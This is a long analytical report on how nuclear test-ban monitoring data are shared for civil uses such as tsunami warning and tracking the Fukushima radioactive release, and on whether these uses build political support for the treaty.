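# Civil and Scientific Uses of Nuclear Test-Ban Monitoring Data and Whether They Win Political Support

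## The monitoring network and who could use its data before 2004

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, military or civil, in every environment. To check that states comply, its negotiators provided for a worldwide network of stations, the International Monitoring System (IMS). The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea, and very low-frequency sound and radioactive material in the air. Nuclear explosions are rare, so most of what the network picks up comes from other sources, such as earthquakes, quarry blasts, volcanoes and reactors.

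Seismologists were interested in these records before the treaty existed. During the negotiations, the US Advanced Research Projects Agency asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, how the monitoring data might best serve seismology as a whole. The CTBTO, the organization in Vienna that prepares the treaty's verification, has long presented the data's civil uses (any use other than checking for nuclear explosions, including scientific research) as a reason for states to join. It is much less certain that these uses win the organization political support.

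### The treaty and its status

Article I of the treaty, which the CTBTO reprints in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), bars parties from carrying out any nuclear explosion or taking part in anyone else's. The ban has no lower threshold, so even a very small test violates it.

The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty text on 10 September 1996, and 71 states signed on 24 September, the day it opened for signature. The treaty is still not in force because it takes effect only 180 days after 44 named countries, the Annex 2 states, have all ratified it. According to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), these are the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, and that had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. By August 2025, 187 states had signed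 and 178 had ratified, including only 35 of the 44. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed.

Until the treaty enters into force, a Preparatory Commission does the work. The states that had signed the treaty (the States Signatories) set it up in November 1996, and each has a seat on it. Its Provisional Technical Secretariat opened in Vienna in March 1997. Both bodies are commonly called the CTBTO. The founding resolution, as published by the CTBTO, lets the Commission run the monitoring network and its data centre provisionally until they are formally commissioned. The Commission cannot inspect the site of a suspected test, because states may request an on-site inspection only once the treaty is in force.

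The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the organization's two main activities as preparing the verification system and promoting signature and ratification of the treaty. The CTBTO therefore advocates for the treaty as well as operating its instruments, which is a reason for caution about its own accounts of how useful its data are.

### Four ways of detecting an explosion

The treaty lists 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the CTBTO's count, at the end of 2025, 293 stations were certified as meeting all the technical requirements, eight more were complete but uncertified, and work had not started on thirteen.

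Seismic stations, which measure ground motion, matter most for catching a secret test because every known nuclear explosion since 1980 has taken place underground. The plan calls for 50 primary stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones, which send data when the centre in Vienna asks for them. Many of the primary stations are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over several kilometres whose signals analysts add together to detect faint events. Earthquakes, mining blasts and accidental explosions all leave seismic traces. To tell a bomb from an earthquake, analysts compare the event's size as measured from waves that pass through the Earth's interior with its size as measured from waves that run along the surface. An explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with the same interior-wave magnitude (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, *CTBTO*, 2012). A large impact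 can also shake the ground enough to register, and in July 2003 the CTBTO ran an article by David McCormack on the front of its newsletter about seismic data in air crash investigations (CTBTO 2003).

Hydroacoustic stations record sound in the sea. Sound travels slowest at a depth of roughly 750 metres, and the layer around that depth traps sound and carries it across whole oceans with little loss. Six of the eleven stations hang hydrophones (underwater microphones) in this layer, in triangles about two kilometres on a side, so that small differences in arrival time give the direction of the source. The other five use seismometers on the shores of steep-sided islands to detect the seismic wave, called a T-phase, that forms when the sound strikes land. These stations cost much less but detect less. Submarine earthquakes and volcanoes, air guns used in seabed surveys, and whales all make sounds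 that carry in the sea. Whale calls mostly lie outside the frequencies that matter for explosions, so the automatic processing in Vienna discards them as noise, and biologists need the raw recordings to study them.

The network's plan includes 60 infrasound stations, which detect small changes in air pressure caused by sound too low for people to hear. Explosions in the atmosphere produce a lot of infrasound. Volcanic eruptions and meteorites do too, and their signals can resemble a bomb's so closely that analysts must review them one by one. Microbaroms, a steady background of infrasound, are easier to dismiss because they last so long.

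Radionuclide stations draw in air and measure its radioactivity. All 80 are to collect particles on a filter, and 40 are also to detect radioactive noble gases such as xenon, which can escape from an underground test even when the particles are trapped. Radionuclide monitoring is the only one of the four methods that can prove an explosion was nuclear. Reactors and fuel-reprocessing plants release some of the same substances, but analysts can often distinguish the sources by the mixture. To estimate where the material came from, analysts use atmospheric transport modelling, which traces the air back from the station, using wind records, to the areas where it might have been. The modelling can also run forwards from a known release to predict where the material will go.

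The four kinds of data also arrive at very different speeds, which determines what else they can be used for. The International Data Centre (IDC), the part of the CTBTO that receives and processes IMS data, now issues its first automatic list of events about an hour after they occur and further lists at four and six hours, according to the CTBTO's page *International Data Centre*. A bulletin checked by analysts follows within two days. Radioactive material may take days or weeks to drift to a station, and laboratory work then adds about three days. This timetable suits a diplomat weighing an accusation, but a coastal warning centre needs the raw signal because it has perhaps minutes to act.

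### Who may see the data

Part I of the treaty's Protocol requires the data centre to give member states "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to all IMS data, raw or processed, and to everything the centre produces from them. Regular deliveries and one-off requests are free. A member may also ask the centre's experts to help identify the source of a particular event, on condition that every other member can see the result. States get this much access because they, rather than the centre, judge what an event was, and a government needs the recordings to decide for itself whether another country has tested a bomb.

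These rights belong to States Parties, the states that have ratified, once the treaty is in force. In November 1998 the Commission decided who would hold them until then; the UN library lists the one-page text as the CTBTO's *Annex 9, Decision on access to IMS data and IDC products* (1998). In practice, any state that has signed the treaty has full access through a secure account. Most receive the data at a national data centre, usually an earthquake institute or a radiation protection agency that also has domestic duties. Ratifying brings a state no additional data, which weakens the case that data will persuade signatories to ratify.

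The restriction comes from Article II, paragraph 7, which requires each party to treat as confidential the information "that it receives in confidence from the Organization" and to use it only in connection with its rights and obligations under the treaty. On a strict reading, a national earthquake institute that receives IMS recordings may use them only to look for nuclear explosions. A looser reading is possible, because Article II does not define "in confidence" and a routine recording of an earthquake is not obviously a secret. Other clauses support a more cautious reading. The CTBTO must protect what it learns about civil and military activities, verification must keep to the subject matter of the treaty, and under Article IV the host states own the stations.

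Article IV also contains the two provisions that advocates of wider use rely on. Paragraph 10 rules out any interpretation of the treaty that restricts "the international exchange of data for scientific purposes". In paragraph 12 the parties promise to exchange verification technologies as fully as possible, partly so that all of them can benefit from peaceful uses of those technologies. Neither provision obliges the CTBTO to give anyone data, because paragraph 10 protects exchanges that states choose to make, and paragraph 12 covers technologies and dealings among member states.

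The strict reading prevailed. *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* (2022), a guide for researchers, attributes the general closure of IMS data to Article II, paragraph 7. It describes an exception based on ownership, under which a host state may publish recordings from its own stations, and several now do. Before 2004, scientists in signatory countries therefore depended on the goodwill of their national data centres, while those in countries that had not signed, such as India, had no claim to the data. The virtual Data Exploitation Centre later gave outside researchers a regular channel for access.

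### The dispute over other uses

The Commission argued for years about releasing the data, with little result. It works by consensus, and when agreement fails, its chairman must defer any vote for 24 hours and keep seeking agreement. A few reluctant governments could therefore slow a decision that most wanted. Governments that opposed release could cite the word "exclusively" in Article II and their ownership of their own stations, while those that favoured it could cite paragraph 10 of Article IV. The treaty does not say which provision takes precedence.

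The Secretariat was building a data centre and wanted outside scientists to help improve it, so it had a practical interest in allowing some access to the data. Working Group B, the Commission's committee on verification, accepted access for that purpose only, which excluded a geologist who simply wanted to study earthquakes. The rules appear in the CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors*, an annex to the report of the Commission's fourteenth session. Only an organization under contract to the Secretariat could receive data, and only the data that its task required. No more than three named people per contract could request data. The contractor could not pass the data on, and access ended with the contract. It also had to send the Secretariat an advance copy of any publication, which counted as approved if no objection came within five working days. Contractors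 could not receive bulletins that included event screening, the step that filters out events consistent with natural causes.

Seismologists asked for far more. In January 2001 a working group of the International Federation of Digital Seismograph Networks (FDSN) met in Japan to decide whether to approach the CTBTO. The European network ORFEUS had already written to it and received a reply. According to *Minutes of FDSN Working Group IV on CTBT Issues* (Ahern, 2001), the group called for a letter asking the CTBTO for all seismic, infrasound and hydroacoustic data, but not radionuclide data, as quickly as was "technically and politically possible". Florian Haslinger of the CTBTO told the meeting that it would also be useful to get states to support the release. He evidently saw that the scientists would have to make their case through their own governments.

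The same caution applied to weather data. Infrasound and radionuclide stations also take meteorological readings, which interested the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency that coordinates weather services. According to a WMO paper, Working Group B discussed the matter as a confidentiality issue and recommended that the Secretariat open talks on a formal agreement. Temperature readings seem unlikely to reveal anything sensitive. The delay appears to have been about precedent, since other outside bodies would ask for the data once one had it.

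In 2002, the Commission widened access slightly by agreeing to release seismic data, though only old data, to the International Seismological Centre, a non-governmental body in Britain that compiles the world's earthquake records. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, summed up the period as "years of nearly fruitless discussions" on scientific, humanitarian and disaster-relief uses.

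Meanwhile the network was growing more useful. The CTBTO first distributed event lists and bulletins to signatories, for testing, in February 2000, according to its annual report for that year. In its 2003 report, it wrote that by the end of that year it had certified 79 stations, about 60 signatories had national data centres, and 527 people had user accounts. The argument over who could use the data did not change until the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004. The CTBTO reported in *Northern Sumatra Earthquake and the Subsequent Tsunami on 26 December 2004* (2005) that 78 of its stations had recorded the earthquake and that the first automatic list had gone out to signatories about two hours later.

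### The claim that civil benefits sustain support

While the Commission was still arguing over releasing the data, the CTBTO was promoting their civil and scientific uses. In a 1998 press release, *CTBT offers signatory states additional benefits*, it suggested that the data might provide evidence on global warming and help to locate submarine accidents. By late 2003, promoting such uses had become part of the campaign for ratification. In its newsletter, the CTBTO (2003) reported on an action plan that included demonstrating civil and scientific benefits, holding regional seminars and giving legal help to governments preparing to ratify.

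This rests on the political claim that a verification body doing useful everyday work will keep its members' support through long periods when there is no violation to detect. The claim is plausible because an earthquake institute or weather service that comes to depend on the data has a reason to defend the treaty inside its own government, including in countries with no nuclear neighbours and little interest in arms control.

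Support here means what states do for the CTBTO, which can be measured in four ways. Signature and ratification have exact dates. Payment is the most regular measure, because the organization bills each signatory every year for an assessed contribution, its share of the budget on a scale adapted from the UN's. Station data show whether a host government keeps its instruments running and lets the recordings go to Vienna, which it can stop doing without withdrawing its signature. Political defence, meaning what a government says and does for the organization when others attack it or want to cut it, is the hardest to measure.

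None of these proves on its own that the data's benefits won political support. The 71 states that signed on the first day did so before the network had produced any data, and a government that favours the treaty for security reasons will probably pay its bill and also make good use of the recordings, without one causing the other. Timing, where it is known, is better evidence because it can show whether a state's conduct changed after it began to receive a benefit, and whether states that received none behaved differently.

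## Tsunami warning agreements, 2004 to 2026

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed roughly 227,000 people in 14 countries. The IMS recorded the earthquake that caused it at 71 seismic stations, six hydroacoustic stations and one infrasound station, according to the United Nations' *International Data Centre of Preparatory Commission for CTBTO in Vienna* (2005). Seven states in the wider region, including Indonesia, Thailand and Kenya, had national data centres that received data from Vienna, and any that subscribed to the raw recordings got them almost immediately. But no adequate warning reached the coasts at risk.

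Berger (2004), in *Another missed warning?*, relayed a Washington Post report that the CTBTO could not alert governments because its offices had closed for the holidays. He added a more serious obstacle, which was that the network had no means of sending early warnings to the region. The Secretariat had designed the IDC to find small signals, which did not have to be interpreted within minutes. When the first automatic event list went out, two hours after the earthquake, the waves had struck Sumatra and were reaching Thailand and Sri Lanka. The IDC also could not automatically determine how the fault had moved, which affects whether an earthquake lifts the sea. The IMS has no instruments that detect a tsunami directly.

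Lassina Zerbo, who then ran the IDC, described the following days in the International Atomic Energy Agency's magazine, IAEA Bulletin (2005). His analysts' bulletins for 26 and 27 December listed 1,137 events, of which 1,054 were aftershocks. A normal day has about 60 events. India, where the waves killed more than 10,000 people, had no right to any of these data because it had not signed the treaty.

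### The decisions of 2005 to 2010

The Commission had argued for years over releasing data, but it acted less than ten weeks after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. At a special session on 4 March 2005, it told the Secretariat to find out which data might help with tsunami warning. The Secretariat could also run tests, on request, with national authorities and with warning organizations recognised by UNESCO. Under the decision, this work "must not divert or change the task" of preparing the verification system (CTBTO, 2005).

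That clause addressed some delegations' fear that the CTBTO would turn into a disaster agency. The Arms Control Association reported that China and Israel, usually strict about confidentiality, did not oppose releasing the data. Brazil and Argentina urged caution because they thought the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, would have even less reason to ratify it if it could rely on continuous IMS data without doing so. Most other signatories were unconvinced, and one Western diplomat called it the wrong issue to play politics with. But Brazil and Argentina's argument also weakens the CTBTO's case for using civil benefits to promote ratification.

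A confidential options paper by the Secretariat put the minimum cost of sending raw data from some stations at $250,000 a year, only about a quarter of one per cent of the CTBTO's $105 million budget for 2005.

UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC), which coordinates tsunami warning worldwide, nominated two centres for the trial, in Hawaii and Tokyo. Both had agreed to cover the Indian Ocean until the region had its own system. Malaysia was also receiving test data by the end of 2005, according to the CTBTO's annual report for that year, and Australia joined the trial too. *Japan to use nuke test monitor for tsunami alerts* (The Japan Times, September 2005) reported that Japan's meteorological agency would start work in the next fiscal year on a system to use the data. The agency was by then sending alerts to 26 countries on the Indian Ocean and the north-western Pacific.

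Zerbo had said the CTBTO could either forward raw recordings for the warning centres to analyse or locate large earthquakes itself and send out the results. His staff tried the second option but needed about twenty minutes per earthquake, which he considered too slow. When the Commission made the service permanent in November 2006, it approved only the forwarding of seismic and hydroacoustic data. The CTBTO therefore did not have to judge which earthquakes were dangerous, which would have required staff on duty day and night.

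The Secretariat then wrote a standard contract, and on 11 August 2008 Japan became the first state to sign an arrangement. Yukiya Amano, who signed for Japan, said the country was now "authorized legally to use CTBTO data to issue a tsunami warning" (CTBTO 2008). Tokyo had been receiving data on a test basis since 2005, so the delay of more than three years probably did little harm to safety. The Philippines and Australia signed next.

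The CTBTO and UNESCO concluded an agreement on tsunami warning in 2010. Roblin and Kalinowski (2015) reported in *Transmission of Raw Waveform Data* that fifteen centres in fourteen countries were taking part by the end of 2014, and called tsunami warning the most widespread and publicised civil use of the IMS. Chile became the 17th participating country in December 2020, Venezuela the 20th in February 2024 and Cuba the 21st in September 2025. Peru signed on 5 December 2025, bringing the total to 23 centres in 22 countries.

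The CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning* page lists the 22 countries:

- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand
- **Europe:** France, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Russia, Spain and Türkiye
- **The Americas:** Chile, Cuba, Honduras, Peru, the United States and Venezuela
- **Africa:** Madagascar

The list includes the United States, which has not ratified the treaty, and still includes Russia, which revoked its ratification. A later section covers whether other states signed tsunami warning agreements before or after they ratified.

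### What an agreement contains

The CTBTO's *Standard Agreement on the Provision of Data for Tsunami Warning Purposes* (2007) is two pages long and commits the CTBTO to very little. The CTBTO supplies the data "as is" and accepts no responsibility for their quality or timeliness. Verification takes priority over the service, and according to the text, the CTBTO does not staff its operations around the clock. Neither side pays the other, but the CTBTO provides data only as far as its funds allow. Either side may leave with three months' notice.

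The centre may use the data only for tsunami warning and may not pass them on. Its scientists need written permission to publish work that shows the recordings in recognisable form. These confidentiality duties continue after the agreement ends. The Commission thus kept its strict reading of the treaty's confidentiality clause and made one narrow exception.

Each centre fills in a form naming the stations and channels it wants. The Commission has approved in advance the release of data from primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. For auxiliary seismic stations, a centre needs the host country's consent. The host may consent once for all centres or decide case by case, and the standard agreement includes a model letter for requesting consent.

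UNESCO decides which organizations qualify for an agreement. Its Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC) keeps a list of recognised warning organizations, and an agreement ends immediately if UNESCO withdraws its recognition. Regional centres such as those in Hawaii and Tokyo send threat messages to other governments, and each national authority decides whether to order an evacuation. Neither the CTBTO nor UNESCO warns the public.

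Signatories already had the right to near-real-time IMS data, but an agreement adds the legal certainty that Amano mentioned, which earthquake institutes had lacked under the strict reading of the treaty. Under an agreement, the data also go directly to the warning centre, which helps where a different agency runs the national data centre. In Peru, for example, the navy runs the warning centre. In 2005, Zerbo thought some countries were probably already using the recordings for disaster warning through their national data centres.

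The conditions that the Commission adopted in 2006 do not require a country to sign the treaty, but the CTBTO presents the scheme as a service to its member states, and all 22 participating countries have signed. India still had not signed in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). India can benefit anyway, because the confidentiality rule covers the recordings but exempts warnings based on them. A warning from Tokyo or Hawaii may therefore draw on IMS data and go to any government. Withholding such warnings would be indefensible, but sharing them lets a country get much of the benefit without joining.

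### From seismic waves to a warning

An earthquake's fastest wave, the P wave, travels at about 8 kilometres per second near the top of the Earth's mantle, so a station 1,000 kilometres away records it after roughly two minutes. To locate the earthquake, a warning centre finds the place and time that best fit the arrival times at several stations. A single array can narrow the search because it also shows the direction the wave came from. Zerbo pointed out in 2005 that tsunami centres were not yet using this method.

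The centre then estimates the earthquake's magnitude. It usually bases its first estimate on the P waves. This is fast but unreliable for the very largest earthquakes, because a fault hundreds of kilometres long takes minutes to break. The fault that caused the 2011 earthquake off Japan took about two and a half minutes. A better estimate comes from the W phase, a slow vibration that follows the P wave. Analysts can also use it to work out how the fault moved. Faults that push the sea floor up or down usually move much more water than faults that slide sideways.

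In the United States, an earthquake above magnitude 7.1 near a Pacific subduction zone, where one plate slides under another, triggers one of four levels of alert, according to Temblor's *Upgrading Tsunami Warning Systems for Faster and More Accurate Alerts*. A computer model then forecasts the waves along each coast. Sea-level gauges and pressure sensors on the ocean floor show whether there is a tsunami, and the warning centre uses their readings to revise or cancel its messages.

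Delayed data and missing stations both cause problems early in this process. If recordings take three minutes to reach the centre, transmission takes longer than the P wave's journey from a nearby earthquake to the station. Missing stations leave gaps around the source, which makes its position less certain, and the centre may have to wait for the wave to reach stations farther away. In the CTBTO's *New tsunami arrangements*, Tibor Tóth, then its head, put the reliability of its dedicated links at close to 100 per cent and that of other international arrangements at 82 per cent. If the second figure is taken at face value and stations fail independently, the five stations nearest to an earthquake would all be reporting only about 37 per cent of the time. The CTBTO did not explain how it had measured either figure.

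### Underwater sound and infrasound

Hydrophones can provide the length of the rupture, which the first seismic estimates lack. As a fault breaks, each stretch of it in turn sends sound into the sea, so the direction of the sound reaching a hydrophone station shifts as the break moves along the fault. Analysts know the distance to the earthquake from the seismic data, so they can convert this shift into a length. A short rupture would hardly change the direction, but one of 1,200 kilometres, about as long as the one in 2004, would change it by more than 20 degrees at a station 2,800 kilometres to the side. That is roughly the distance from the 2004 epicentre to the hydrophones at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean.

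This method is too slow for the nearest coasts, because sound travels through the sea at about 1.5 kilometres per second and would need half an hour to cover those 2,800 kilometres. A tsunami in deep water moves at only about 0.2 kilometres per second, however, so the sound still reaches the far side of an ocean hours ahead of it. The CTBTO's *Seismic shift*, published in or after 2024, described the use of underwater sound to judge tsunami risk as something that researchers were still exploring. Centres have been able to request hydroacoustic data since the trial, but this access is of limited use until someone develops the method into a routine procedure.

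Tsunamis from volcanoes are harder to warn of because they can occur without a large earthquake, and the Pacific centre in Hawaii issues its messages when an earthquake passes magnitude 6.5. The eruption of Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai on 15 January 2022 sent a tsunami across the Pacific and a pressure wave through the atmosphere around the world. Infrasound stations can detect such a wave and find its direction, and two or more of them can locate the source. The wave travels at about 300 metres per second, so it covers 1,000 kilometres in about 56 minutes, nearly half an hour less than a tsunami crossing water 4,000 metres deep.

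Infrasound could have helped distant islands, but the Tongan capital, about 65 kilometres from the volcano, would have needed a station close by. Tonga had also not joined the treaty at the time. It became the 188th signatory and the 179th state to ratify only in July 2026 (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*).

In *The 15th anniversary of the “Tsunami Agreement” between UNESCO and CTBTO*, a poster by UNESCO staff, Necmioglu, Aliaga and colleagues cite Hunga Tonga as proof of infrasound's value, though they misdate the event to 2015. They note that the 2010 agreement refers to all IMS waveform data, which includes infrasound, and argue that agencies that monitor volcanoes for a national warning system should receive it. The contracts with individual centres are still narrower than the 2010 agreement. The standard text of 2007 leaves infrasound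 out, and the CTBTO (2025) described Peru's agreement as covering seismic and hydroacoustic data.

The Japan Weather Association has also explored using infrasound to detect tsunamis. A tsunami raises and lowers the sea surface like the membrane of a loudspeaker, producing infrasound that travels faster than the wave itself. The CTBTO (2015) reported the idea as a way to improve early warning in future.

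### The claim of three minutes

The CTBTO has long said that its data save time. In 2008 Tóth told Japan's representatives that about 90 per cent of the IMS data reached Tokyo within 30 seconds, while other systems took around 180 seconds on average. When the Philippines and Australia signed, he said the data added two to two and a half minutes for warning and evacuating people. By March 2011 the CTBTO claimed "up to three minutes lead-time compared with most data from other sources", and its website still carries a similar claim.

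These figures appear to describe how fast recordings travel from a station to a warning centre. Faster delivery makes a warning earlier by the same amount only if the centre would otherwise have been waiting for those recordings. The CTBTO has not published the underlying comparison with its claim, and the 2008 average for other systems is now old.

Three more minutes of warning can matter a great deal. A tsunami's speed is the square root of the product of the water's depth and the acceleration of gravity (9.8 metres per second squared). In water 4,000 metres deep, that is 198 metres per second, so the wave travels about 36 kilometres in three minutes. Where the water is 50 metres deep, the wave slows to about 22 metres per second and travels about four kilometres in the same time. Someone walking briskly covers about 270 metres in three minutes, which may be enough to reach higher ground.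 The 2011 tsunami took about seven hours to reach Hawaii, where three more minutes would have made almost no difference.

The time saved is worth most on coasts close to the earthquake, but a country there with a dense network of its own has the least need of data sent through Vienna. On 11 March 2011, Japan's meteorological agency issued a major tsunami warning three minutes after the earthquake, Live Science reported, and the Pacific centre in Hawaii followed within nine. In some places the water had risen by more than three metres about half an hour after the earthquake, according to Scientific American. Japan has one of the best seismic networks in the world, with many stations close to the fault. Its warning took three minutes in all, so it can hardly have depended on a data link that saved two and a half minutes.

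The CTBTO said that about 20 of its stations had sent data to seven centres in the region and that this helped them to issue swift alerts. The help was probably real for the centres farther away, but the CTBTO did not say which alert went out earlier because of it. In the CTBTO's *One year after Fukushima*, it added that all 140 of its working seismic stations had recorded the earthquake. That is a measure of how well the network listens, and it would be equally true if the data had reached the warning centres an hour late. (The same network later followed the radioactive release from the Fukushima reactors.)

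The more serious failure that day was underestimating the earthquake's size. Japan's first estimate was magnitude 7.9, and under the division of labour between the centres, Hawaii used the same figure in its first bulletins. The true magnitude was 9.0 or 9.1, which means at least 45 times as much energy, and the first forecasts of wave height in Japan were too low. W phase inversion, a better method, gave the US Geological Survey a first internal estimate of 9.0 after 20 minutes from only six channels of data, according to *Real-time W phase inversion during the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake*. The Hawaii centre had 8.8 after 22 minutes and 9.0 after 40. Distant IMS stations could contribute to such a calculation, but faster transmission would not shorten the time the waves need to reach them.

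Warning centres still revise their magnitude estimates upwards. When an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 struck off Kamchatka in July 2025, the Hawaii centre sent its first message within ten minutes and raised its estimate from 8.0 to 8.7 and then 8.8, according to a draft assessment by the PTWS (2025), the intergovernmental system for tsunami warning in the Pacific.

Sardina, Koyanagi and Weinstein (2020), scientists at the Hawaii centre, calculated in *Baseline Assessment of the Importance of Contributions from Regional Seismic Networks* when the first P wave would reach the stations of the Global Seismographic Network, a worldwide research network, and then added stations that regional networks contribute. The added stations made detection more than three minutes earlier for earthquakes around South America, the south-west Pacific, Indonesia and several other regions. The centre's median response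 time fell to under six minutes over the same years. The gain in detection time is as large as the one the CTBTO claims, but it comes from having more stations near the earthquake, and the study attributes it to regional networks. The CTBTO's figure concerns transmission, so the study neither confirms nor refutes it.

*Speed vs. Precision* (Sardina, Weinstein and McCreery, 2021) compared 742 preliminary messages that the centre had sent since 2003 with the official tsunami messages that followed. The magnitude stayed the same in 55 per cent of cases, despite up to 20 minutes of additional work, and got worse in 18 per cent. It improved in the remaining 27 per cent, typically by 0.1. Waiting for data from more stations may therefore delay the official message without improving the magnitude estimate, except in the largest and most complex earthquakes, where the scientists often need longer.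 This supports the CTBTO's emphasis on speed but weakens the case for adding stations beyond those whose data arrive first.

Japan's regional centre has received IMS data since 2005, yet its first advisories for four earthquakes in October and November 2023, from south of Honshu to Vanuatu, took between 11 and 23 minutes, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Report from Northwest Pacific Tsunami Advisory Center (NWPTAC)* (2024). There was less reason to hurry because these earthquakes, with magnitudes between 6.6 and 7.2, posed little danger beyond their own areas. Still, most of that time went on the seismic waves' travel and on analysis, which a faster link from Vienna would not shorten.

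### What centres would lose without IMS data

Data from Vienna appear to play a smaller part in Australia's tsunami warnings than its representative suggested at the signing by saying that they "provide the backbone to these national operations". Australia's warning centre receives real-time data from about 100 Australian and 500 international seismic stations, according to Geoscience Australia's *Joint Australian Tsunami Warning Centre (JATWC)*. In 2015 the CTBTO was sending data from around 100 stations in total to all participating centres, so even if Australia took data from every one, they would make up about a sixth of its stations. Some IMS stations also belong to other networks or publish their recordings, so a centre that lost its feed from Vienna could replace part of it.

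India, which has no tsunami warning agreement with the CTBTO, is a rough comparison. TRT World's *From disaster to detection* describes how India's centre in Hyderabad issues warnings using its own seismic sensors, satellite links and ocean-floor pressure recorders. A large country with money and engineers can evidently manage without the CTBTO. It is less clear how well Madagascar or Honduras would manage, although both could still rely on messages from regional centres.

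Losing IMS data would matter most in thinly covered parts of the world, such as remote islands and the southern oceans, and when other networks' links fail. Christa von Hillebrandt-Andrade, who chaired the warning system for the Caribbean, made a modest case for the data in 2015, saying that they "can complement those of local and regional stations". A proper test of their value would replay past earthquakes with and without the IMS stations and compare the times and magnitudes of the resulting messages. The CTBTO has not mentioned such a test in its statements about lead time, though the warning centres have the records to run one.

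Sharing data for tsunami warning may matter more to the IMS than to the warning centres. Necmioglu and colleagues observe that in most countries the same agency runs both the national data centre and the tsunami warning centre, and they see tsunami warning as a way to sustain the IMS in the long term. They apply the political claim for civil benefits to the upkeep of the network, but their poster gives no figures on budgets or station maintenance to support it.

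## Tracking radioactive material from Fukushima in 2011

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 also cut off the electricity at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant on Japan's east coast. The three reactors that had been running shut down automatically, but without power the operators could not keep the fuel cool, and it partly or wholly melted. From 12 March the plant released radioactive gases and particles into the air. IMS instruments could track the release around the world, but the Commission's 2006 decision on disaster warning did not cover radionuclide data, so the CTBTO had no authority to publish them.

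### How a radionuclide station works

A radionuclide station pumps 900 to 1,000 cubic metres of air an hour through a fibre filter for 24 hours. The filter then sits for 24 hours so that the short-lived products of radon, a natural gas that seeps out of the ground, can decay. A germanium detector then counts the gamma rays from the filter for 24 hours and sorts them by energy.

Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at fixed energies. A peak at 364.5 kiloelectronvolts indicates iodine-131, for example, and one at 661.7 indicates caesium-137. The size of the peak shows how much of the isotope is present. The whole cycle takes 72 hours, but stations send preliminary results every two hours during counting, so analysts in Vienna get a first indication about 50 hours after sampling starts. This description comes from *Detection of Radionuclides Emitted During the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*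 (2011), by Stoehlker, Nikkinen and Gheddou of the CTBTO's staff.

The stations can detect caesium-137 at about one millionth of a becquerel per cubic metre of air, where one becquerel is one atomic decay per second. A day's sample is roughly 20,000 cubic metres of air, so at that concentration the filter would hold 0.02 becquerels, or one decay every 50 seconds. According to Stohl, Seibert and colleagues (2012), in *Xenon-133 and caesium-137 releases into the atmosphere*, typical national monitoring networks need concentrations about a thousand times higher. National networks have many more stations, however.

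The filters also miss most of the iodine, because they catch only particles and iodine travels mostly as a gas. After Fukushima, a group of European laboratories that also sampled with charcoal found that about 77 per cent of the iodine-131 in the air was gas. The true iodine level was therefore around four times what an IMS filter showed, which matters for calculating radiation doses.

Xenon passes through filters, so some stations have a separate system that draws in air and traps the xenon on activated charcoal. It then purifies the gas and counts the decays of four xenon isotopes, with half-lives from nine hours to twelve days. Each sample takes 12 or 24 hours to collect, and results are ready 31 to 48 hours after collection starts. When the accident happened, the CTBTO had 60 certified particle stations, and 24 xenon systems were sending data.

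### From Takasaki around the northern hemisphere

The nearest station, Takasaki, about 200 kilometres south-west of the plant, made the first detection, which the CTBTO dates to 12 March. Stoehlker and colleagues report that the filter under the detector was clean and that the gamma rays came from contaminated air in the building and from the detector's shielding. The signal showed that the plume had arrived, but it could not be used to work out how strong the plume was.

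Power cuts then stopped the detector's cooling, and the station, which was the closest to the accident, could not measure the filter that had collected air from 14 to 15 March. Dose-rate readings by the station operator indicated that this was the most radioactive filter. It stayed at the station because public transport regulations prohibited sending it to a laboratory. The next filter spent only about an hour on the detector and gave 15 becquerels of iodine-131 and 5.6 of caesium-137 per cubic metre. A day later, the caesium reading was more than 300 times lower and the iodine reading about 270 times lower.

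The plume is easier to follow after that. The dates below come from the CTBTO, except those for Hawaii and Stockholm, which come from Stohl and colleagues.

| Date in 2011 | Where stations detected the release |
|---|---|
| 12 March | Takasaki, Japan |
| 14 March | Eastern Russia |
| 16 March | West coast of the United States |
| 19 March | Oahu, Hawaii (xenon-133) |
| 22 March | Stockholm (xenon-133) |
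| 23 March | Iceland |
| 26 March | Across the whole northern hemisphere |
| By 13 April | Australia, Fiji, Malaysia and Papua New Guinea |

The plume reached Hawaii later than the American mainland, even though Hawaii is nearer to Japan, because the wind first carried the air to the eastern Pacific and then curved south and back west. The Russian date may be too early for particles, since Stoehlker and colleagues place the arrival of iodine-131 at Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky around 17 March.

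By 13 April, more than 35 stations had detected material from the plant. The final count was more than 40 stations and about 1,600 samples, over 400 of which contained several treaty-relevant isotopes. Besides iodine-131, caesium-137 and xenon-133, the stations found caesium-134 and short-lived isotopes such as tellurium-132. Apart from Takasaki, the highest xenon-133 levels at IMS stations were between 0.1 and 1 becquerel per cubic metre. The CTBTO (2012) reports that infrasound stations also recorded the explosions at the plant.

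The mixture of isotopes showed where the material came from. Caesium-134 builds up slowly in reactor fuel as stable caesium absorbs neutrons, and a bomb makes almost none of it. The ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 was close to 1 at Takasaki, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

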